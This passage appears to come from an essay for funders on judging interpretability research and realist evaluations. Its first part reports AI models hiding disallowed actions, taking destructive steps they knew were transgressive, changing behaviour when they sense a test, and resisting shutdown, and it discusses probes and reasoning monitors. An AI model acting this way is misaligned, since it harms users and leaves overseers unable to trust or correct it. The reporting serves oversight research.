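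Lindsey's explanation, however, stresses demand. Claude models have carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Either disappointment or demand could explain a move to applied work, but a disappointed team would be expected to drop only the methods that failed, whereas a team under pressure from incidents would be expected to also neglect long-term methods that were still making progress. An evaluator could check this by asking each team which projects it stopped and how they were going at the time.

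### Whether findings change releases

Anthropic has used interpretability repeatedly when assessing models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to put another's internal activity into words and a third to reconstruct the activity from that description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention this, and the researchers corroborated the finding by other methods. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's safety roadmap calls interpretability methods "an important part" of its alignment assessments. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had aimed to make those assessments systematic by October 1. This public promise,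 as well as distrust of behavioral tests, may have encouraged adoption.

It is harder to show that a finding changed a decision, and nobody appears to have documented a release that an interpretability finding stopped or delayed. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but it did so because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The company released the model anyway, and its announcement described the overall level of misaligned behavior as low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and attributed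 the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The first half of the configuration for developers has some support, since Anthropic looked inside its models when it could no longer trust their behavior in tests. The second half has no support yet. Perhaps no finding has been bad enough, staff fixed the problems quietly before release, or the findings mainly reassure readers of the published report. If the findings guide decisions, the worst ones should lead to retraining or a later release date, whereas if they mainly reassure, the reports should get longer without release dates changing. The people who approve releases could also say what finding would have stopped them and whether anyone wrote it down beforehand.

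Decision-makers may also have too little to act on. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how that awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Someone deciding whether to release a model would need to know if it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

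Google DeepMind has adopted interpretability in another way, by putting probes into the public versions of Gemini. Cost probably matters more here than distrust of tests, because a probe reuses computation the model has already done. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes for the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which deployed them to find personal data in text. Goodfire reports that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common ways of using a language model to do the checking, with similar accuracy.

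Monitoring therefore needs its own configuration, in which a company adopts a probe because it is the cheapest adequate check. This is easy for a developer because the probe costs almost nothing, whereas acting on an audit that finds problems may mean missing a release date. A funder who counts both as "adoption" will overestimate developers' willingness to accept such delays.

Regulation has so far given developers little reason to go further. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, and argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Tests of behavior can't provide this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Yet the rules generally accept such tests and documentation, and independent auditors don't routinely get access to a model's internals.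 The EU's AI Act requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but doesn't specify how to verify that they do. A law that only demanded interpretability evidence might lead developers to choose whichever method was easiest to present, because complying with a rule is a different mechanism from believing a finding.

Developers may also find that they don't need to look inside a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in an experiment, Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they made the priority clear in the prompt, it always complied. According to Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also relied on written transcripts of the AI agents' reasoning.

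This may not last. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The configuration can therefore be tested. If loss of trust in outside methods drives adoption, OpenAI should rely more on interpretability in its next few assessments. If it doesn't, something else explains Anthropic's adoption, perhaps that it already had a large interpretability team.

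### What a failed agenda shows

When an agenda disappoints, its technical claim may be false, the people who tried it may have lacked something they needed, or they may have stopped too soon. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What an evaluator should see |
|---|---|
| The technical claim is false | A well-equipped team with full access does no better with the method than with a simpler one, on a problem whose answer is known |
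| A context was missing | The method succeeds for teams that have the missing access, data or skills, and fails for similar teams without them |
| There was too little time | Results keep improving on a measure that researchers chose in advance |

Researchers can create problems with known answers. In one exercise that Nanda and colleagues describe, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it.

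The evidence suggests that the claim made for sparse autoencoders holds for one use but not another. The DeepMind team worked at a frontier developer, so lack of access can't explain its poor results. At Anthropic, sparse autoencoders were no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. Sparse autoencoders therefore don't seem to be the best way to find a concept that researchers already have in mind. They have done better at finding things researchers weren't looking for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place.

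Goodfire's experience with Rakuten doesn't fit the DeepMind result. Goodfire's probes built on sparse autoencoders beat the alternatives when trained on synthetic data and used on real data, a kind of shift under which DeepMind's had failed. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, but the difference could also be due to an unidentified context, perhaps something about the type of data. Each team could test this by running its probes on the other's task.

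Complete reverse-engineering is the hardest case to judge. Nanda and colleagues say that the techniques still fail to reproduce a significant part of a model's activity and that this error "shows no signs of going away", which counts against the explanation that researchers needed more time. They also say they can't rule out success with more time and investment. Supporters of any agenda can ask for another few years or name another missing context, so a funder should ask them at the start what result, by what date, would persuade them to stop.

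Some critics think the DeepMind team is using the wrong measure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore a model's internals favors whatever wins the comparison, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Both are reasonable objections to judging a whole field by this year's tasks. The DeepMind team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, which will tend to eliminate ideas that need two years. But neither objection includes an alternative measure, and the team had already spent much of 2024 on one from which it learned little.

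### Few cases, long delays and an invisible result

About three years passed between Nanda's list and the audit of Sonnet 4.5. A funder evaluating interpretability in 2024 would probably have found a lot of research on sparse autoencoders but little effect on model releases, and might have given up on auditing just before it became useful.

There are also very few cases. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. The teams influence one another. Nanda was at Anthropic when he wrote the list and later joined DeepMind. The DeepMind post uses Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example, and Lindsey helped the DeepMind team describe how his own team works. Both teams turned to applied work within a year or so, but because they are connected,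 this gives an evaluator something closer to one observation than two.

There are more cases within a single company, because each release involves a new assessment and a new decision. Anthropic had about ten releases between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2. An evaluator could compare the releases that had worrying interpretability findings with those that didn't, and check whether staff acted differently. These releases aren't independent of one another either, but the company's leadership and its access to models stay much the same, which makes other differences easier to see.

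Even a perfect record of decisions would not show that interpretability had made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe happens, interpretability may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent. Navaie calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" for the related reason that researchers have to justify confidence that something will never occur. Evaluators therefore have to use intermediate outcomes, such as whether a tool finds goals that researchers planted in a model, whether a developer includes the tool in its audits, whether a bad finding leads to changes in a model, and whether that model then causes fewer incidents.

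Any of these can happen without the next. The June report on Mythos 5 included a worrying interpretability finding, but Anthropic attributed the higher risk rating in September to incidents. A measure can also lose its connection to the aim. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying in their reasoning. It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They suggest choosing a task only if success at it would convince you that you had made progress.

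By that standard, the number of interpretability papers is a poor outcome for a funder to track, and the number of audits that mention interpretability is only slightly better. It would be much more convincing if a developer retrained or delayed a model because of what researchers saw inside it, or if outsiders later confirmed that the retraining had removed the problem and hadn't just taught the model to hide it.

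## Judging whether a realist evaluation has shown anything

Most of the context-mechanism-outcome configurations in a realist evaluation report will sound plausible, but an explanation can sound plausible without having been tested. The reader therefore has to find out what the evaluator did that could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

### What the RAMESES II standards cover

The usual checklist for these reports is RAMESES II, the reporting standards that Wong and colleagues published in 2016. They recruited 35 people from 27 organizations in six countries, about two-thirds of them evaluators of health services, for a Delphi panel, in which experts comment and vote separately over several rounds until they largely agree. In the first round, the panel suggested what a report should contain. In the second, it rated 22 draft items for relevance and wording. The team then merged two items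 and removed one. After a third round, which covered only the merged item, the panel had agreed on 20 items.

The 20 items run from the title to the funding source, and a funder can skim many of them. Items 4 and 15 are the most useful, especially together. Item 4 is the initial program theory. Item 15 covers the findings, including results for different groups or contexts and how the findings changed that theory. If a report has no initial theory, the evaluator has built a theory but hasn't tested one. If the theory is the same at the end as at the start, the evaluator may not have looked very hard for problems.

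Item 10 covers the design, ideally with the original plan attached so that readers can see what changed. Items 12 and 14 cover how the evaluator chose people and who took part. Item 17 covers limitations. Wong and colleagues give the example of an addiction program in Ontario, where evaluators noticed that participants rarely disagreed with the evaluators' theory and warned that this might be because agreeing is easier. Item 20 covers who paid for the evaluation, what part the funder played, and any conflicts of interest.

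A report can include all 20 items and still be wrong. Suppose an evaluator interviews eight fellows picked by the program's director, explains the theory to each, and records that all eight agree. Describing every step in the report would help readers see how weak the evidence is, but it wouldn't make the evidence stronger. Wong and colleagues say that the standards are not a guide to conducting an evaluation, and that they had not been able to study the standards' effects.

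Citing the standards doesn't prove much either. *Understanding Undergraduate Medicines Optimisation Education and Its Importance; a Realist Evaluation* says that its design, conduct and reporting were in keeping with RAMESES II. It also says that realist evaluation can serve to "clarify and describe phenomena, as in this study", but the standards define a realist evaluation as "explanatory rather than simply descriptive".

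A second set of standards covers the quality of the work itself. *Quality and reporting standards, resources, training materials and information for realist evaluation* (Wong, Westhorp and colleagues, 2017) grades an evaluation from inadequate to excellent on eight aspects, including design, sampling and analysis. Testing a theory on whoever happened to be available is graded inadequate, as is splitting results by age or sex without a theoretical reason. But the standards are lenient about rival explanations. An "adequate" design may develop a theory without testing it, and only a "good" one has to let the evaluator investigate alternatives. A funder should insist on a "good" design. One version of the standards is meant for funders, who can use it during the evaluation, while there is time to change the design.

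### Explaining away a failure

The main objection to realist evaluation is that an evaluator can explain any failure afterward by adding a context, so nothing ever refutes the theory. Suppose an evaluator predicts that a stipend will help fellows with full-time jobs because they can take leave, but it doesn't help them. Most of these fellows have young children, so the evaluator narrows the theory to employed people without young children. Two childless fellows also gained nothing, but both had unhelpful managers, so the evaluator adds that as another context. After two failed predictions, the theory fits every fellow, but the evaluator could have made it fit the opposite results just as easily.

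The breadth of the realist idea of context makes it tempting to rearrange a configuration that has failed. *Understanding 'context' in realist evaluation and synthesis* (Greenhalgh and Manzano, 2021) quotes Pawson as saying that context can mean "absolutelybloodyeverything". It also notes that trust can be either context or a mechanism. An evaluator whose configuration has failed could therefore move trust from one category to the other.

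RAMESES II encourages evaluators to discuss findings that seemed to refute the theory but that "other contextual influences" could explain. A report is better with this discussion than without it, but a reader should treat any context that first appears there as a new hypothesis.

Even a small study leaves a lot of room for such adjustments. The Gold Coast evaluators interviewed ten clinicians and listed five contexts, four mechanisms and seven outcomes. Taking one of each gives 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 possible configurations, or 14 for every person interviewed. If a configuration can include several contexts at once, there are 31 possible sets of contexts and 868 configurations. Most of these would make no sense, which limits the evaluators' freedom, but ten interviews still can't rule out many of the rest.

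Chance adds to the problem. Suppose an evaluator records 20 yes-or-no facts about each of ten fellows, and none of the facts is related to who succeeds. If yes and no are equally likely, the chance that a given fact matches either success or failure in at least eight of the ten cases is 112/1,024, or about 11%. The chance that at least one of the 20 facts does so is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. An evaluator who looks for a context that separates the successes from the failures will therefore usually find one, and someone interviewed will probably have said something that seems to explain it.

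### The realist reply

Realists reply that evaluators should revise a theory when they find an exception. Programs work in some places and fail in others, and an evaluator who gave up a theory at the first failure would learn very little. According to BetterEvaluation's page, the next study should test the refined theory in a different context. Evaluators can also compare it with rival theories that explain the same exception.

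Adding a context to explain an exception is a good answer if it predicts something new; otherwise it only describes the exception. If some employed fellows gained nothing because they had young children, paying for childcare should help them, and employed fellows without children should gain in the next cohort. If the obstacle was managers who refused leave, money for childcare would change little.

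Evaluators sometimes reject their theories. Itad dropped the idea that training gives a project a foot in the door, and the team behind the bullying trial predicted that poorer students would gain most, then reported that they had not. But after seeing training fail in Pakistan, Itad also added the condition that training needs incentives to work. That condition may well be right, but the failure in Pakistan can't also serve as a test of it.

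A funder with a single report has no later study to consult, and there may never be one. If there is, it may come from the same team and the same sites, as happened with the African research programs. The reply therefore depends on what evaluators do in practice.

### What reviews of practice have found

Reviews of realist evaluations are not very encouraging. In *Is realist evaluation keeping its promise?*, Marchal, Van Belle and colleagues (2012) looked at published evaluations in health systems research and found that evaluators differed greatly in how deeply they applied realist ideas. The evaluators also disagreed about what a mechanism is and how it differs from an essential piece of context, and many complained of a lack of guidance.

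RAMESES II gave some guidance in 2016, but the confusion continued. Greenhalgh and Manzano examined 40 realist studies published in 2018, including reviews and protocols, and only 18 defined context. They chose the 40 for variety, so 45% isn't a reliable estimate of how many studies in the whole field define it. One study of how teachers learn from their peers kept its hypotheses about mechanisms separate from those about contexts, and nearly all its findings amounted to the claim that the activity works better when some feature is present.

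Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo reviewed 283 realist evaluations published in journals. Of these, 167 explicitly reported contexts, mechanisms and outcomes, and 102 (36%) linked the three in configurations with one mechanism each. This is a fairly basic test of form, and the reviewers warn that passing it doesn't make an evaluation good. They cite an earlier review in which many of the supposed mechanisms were really program activities.

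These two reviews assessed how evaluators used the method but did not check whether the configurations held up in later studies. That would be difficult because an evaluator first has to recognize that two studies concern the same mechanism. An attempt to build a shared database of configurations failed partly for this reason.

*Feasibility and desirability of a realist CMOC database* (Renmans, Westhorp and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to collect published configurations so that beginners could learn from examples and evaluators could build on one another's work. Over seven surveys, 22 experts in realist evaluation judged 27 configurations, though only five people answered each of the last two surveys. The experts disagreed about which configurations were good, and even about whether some contained a mechanism.

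One configuration concerned medical appointments that patients with similar illnesses attend together. Patients who had felt inadequate met others in the same position, corrected their mistaken beliefs about what they could do, and gained confidence. Of ten experts asked to name this mechanism, four accepted the suggested term, "social comparison", five gave different answers from one another, including "peer support", "reciprocity" and "social identification", and one didn't know. The choice of term could affect the advice given to clinics. If patients gain by comparing themselves with others, a clinic should make sure that each group includes someone who is coping well, but if they gain by supporting one another, it should leave them more time to talk.

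Renmans and colleagues abandoned the database. They point out that the quality of a configuration depends on the methods and evidence behind it, which nobody can judge from the configuration alone. If experts can't agree on quality by reading configurations, funders shouldn't expect to either, and would do better to spend the time reading the methods section.

The paper leaves open whether some other database could work. The most promising option for research funders seems to be organizing it by families of programs, such as those that use incentives, instead of by mechanism. Two fellowships can both record what they gave to whom, what they expected to happen, and what did happen, even though they may never agree on whether to call a mechanism "confidence" or "endorsement". Anyone can then see whether a prediction that held at one fellowship failed at the other. For funders who want to combine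 published studies in a realist synthesis, *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)* proposes a new way to judge the quality of such reviews.

### Safeguards to ask for

Most of the safeguards must be in place before the outcomes are known. The evaluator should first write down the rival configurations and what each predicts, then give a dated copy to someone outside the project. For the "freed time" and "endorsement" hypotheses, the earlier table of four kinds of fellow would be enough. Realist evaluators are supposed to revise their plans as they learn, so the document will probably change. If they date each change, readers can still tell predictions from explanations added later.

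In the same document, the evaluator should state what result would make them drop each configuration. With 30 fellows, outcomes alone will rarely be enough to decide this, and it is often easier to check what people did. For example, "freed time" requires fellows with jobs to take leave or cut their hours. If ten out of twelve kept working full time during the program, freed time can't explain the papers those ten wrote.

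Next, the evaluator should test the surviving configurations on a cohort not used to build them. Suppose an irrelevant fact happened to line up with success in eight of the first ten fellows. The chance that it will line up the same way in at least eight of ten new fellows is 56/1,024, or about 5%. If there is no later cohort, the evaluator can set aside some fellows' records at the start and look at them only at the end.

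A configuration might fail because the job market or the abilities of AI systems changed between cohorts. The evaluator should therefore say in advance which changes would excuse a failure, because it will always be possible to find one afterward.

The final report should include the configurations that failed. Three confirmed theories are impressive if the evaluator started with three or four, but much less so if there were twenty. Itad's list of what became of its 14 theories is a good model, particularly because it shows that four were never directly tested.

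Finally, the evaluator should be independent of the program. RAMESES II requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but not to avoid them. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo note that managers and other staff often helped choose the interviewees. Staff are a good source of theories and can correct factual errors in a draft report, but they shouldn't choose the people the evaluator tests those theories on or decide the report's conclusions. The quality standards don't require an independent evaluator or a fresh cohort, so a funder who wants them should put them in the contract.

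### Common faults, and an invented example

| Fault | How it shows in the report | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An activity in place of a mechanism | "Mentoring led to research careers" | What fellows came to believe or decide because of the mentoring |
| A context that the program supplied | "A supportive research culture" | Facts about the fellows' situation before they joined |
| Lists without links | Separate lists of contexts, mechanisms and outcomes | One sentence for each configuration, joining all three |
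| Only an average | A single placement rate | Results for each group that the theory mentions |
| A context added after a failure | An exception, then "closer analysis showed" | When the evaluator added it, and a test on other people |
| No rivals | Every quotation supports the same explanation | Another explanation, and a result that would tell them apart |
| No failures | Every theory turns out to be right | The list of theories at the start, and what became of each |
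| A friendly sample | Staff helped choose the interviewees | Interviews with people who left or gained little |
| Advice that goes beyond the findings | "Expand the program" | Where the theory predicts that the program won't work |

The abstract below is invented, but its faults are common ones:

> This realist evaluation of a six-month alignment fellowship follows the RAMESES II standards. We interviewed 12 of the 30 fellows, whom program staff helped us choose. Most agreed with our theory that a supportive research culture (context) and weekly mentoring (mechanism) lead to research careers (outcome). Of the 30 fellows, 21 now work in alignment. Three of our interviewees left the field despite good mentoring. Closer analysis showed that they lacked resilience, which is therefore an essential context. We recommend opening the fellowship in two more cities and screening applicants for resilience.

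The configuration contains neither a mechanism nor a context, because mentoring is a resource and the fellowship presumably created much of the research culture. The count of 21 successes covers all fellows together, with no breakdown by type of fellow and no comparison group. The interviewees' agreement is weak evidence, because staff helped choose the interviewees and the evaluators told them the theory. The recommendation to expand to two more cities assumes that the mentors there would be just as good.

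Resilience is the most serious problem, because the abstract recommends rejecting people who lack it. The evaluators introduced resilience to explain why three people left, but they may have inferred that those people lacked it from the departures themselves, which would make the explanation circular. The abstract doesn't consider other explanations, such as better offers elsewhere.

The funder can get a better test without waiting for another cohort. The evaluators didn't interview 18 of the 30 fellows. Nine fellows left the field and only three of them were interviewed, so the other six must be among these 18. Someone who doesn't know what became of the 18 could rate their resilience from their original applications, using criteria the evaluators write down first. Someone else could find out which of them had outside job offers. If resilience matters, the six who left should mostly have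 low ratings. Six people are too few to reveal a modest difference, but if their ratings look much like those of the 12 who stayed, the funder has no good reason to start screening applicants for resilience.
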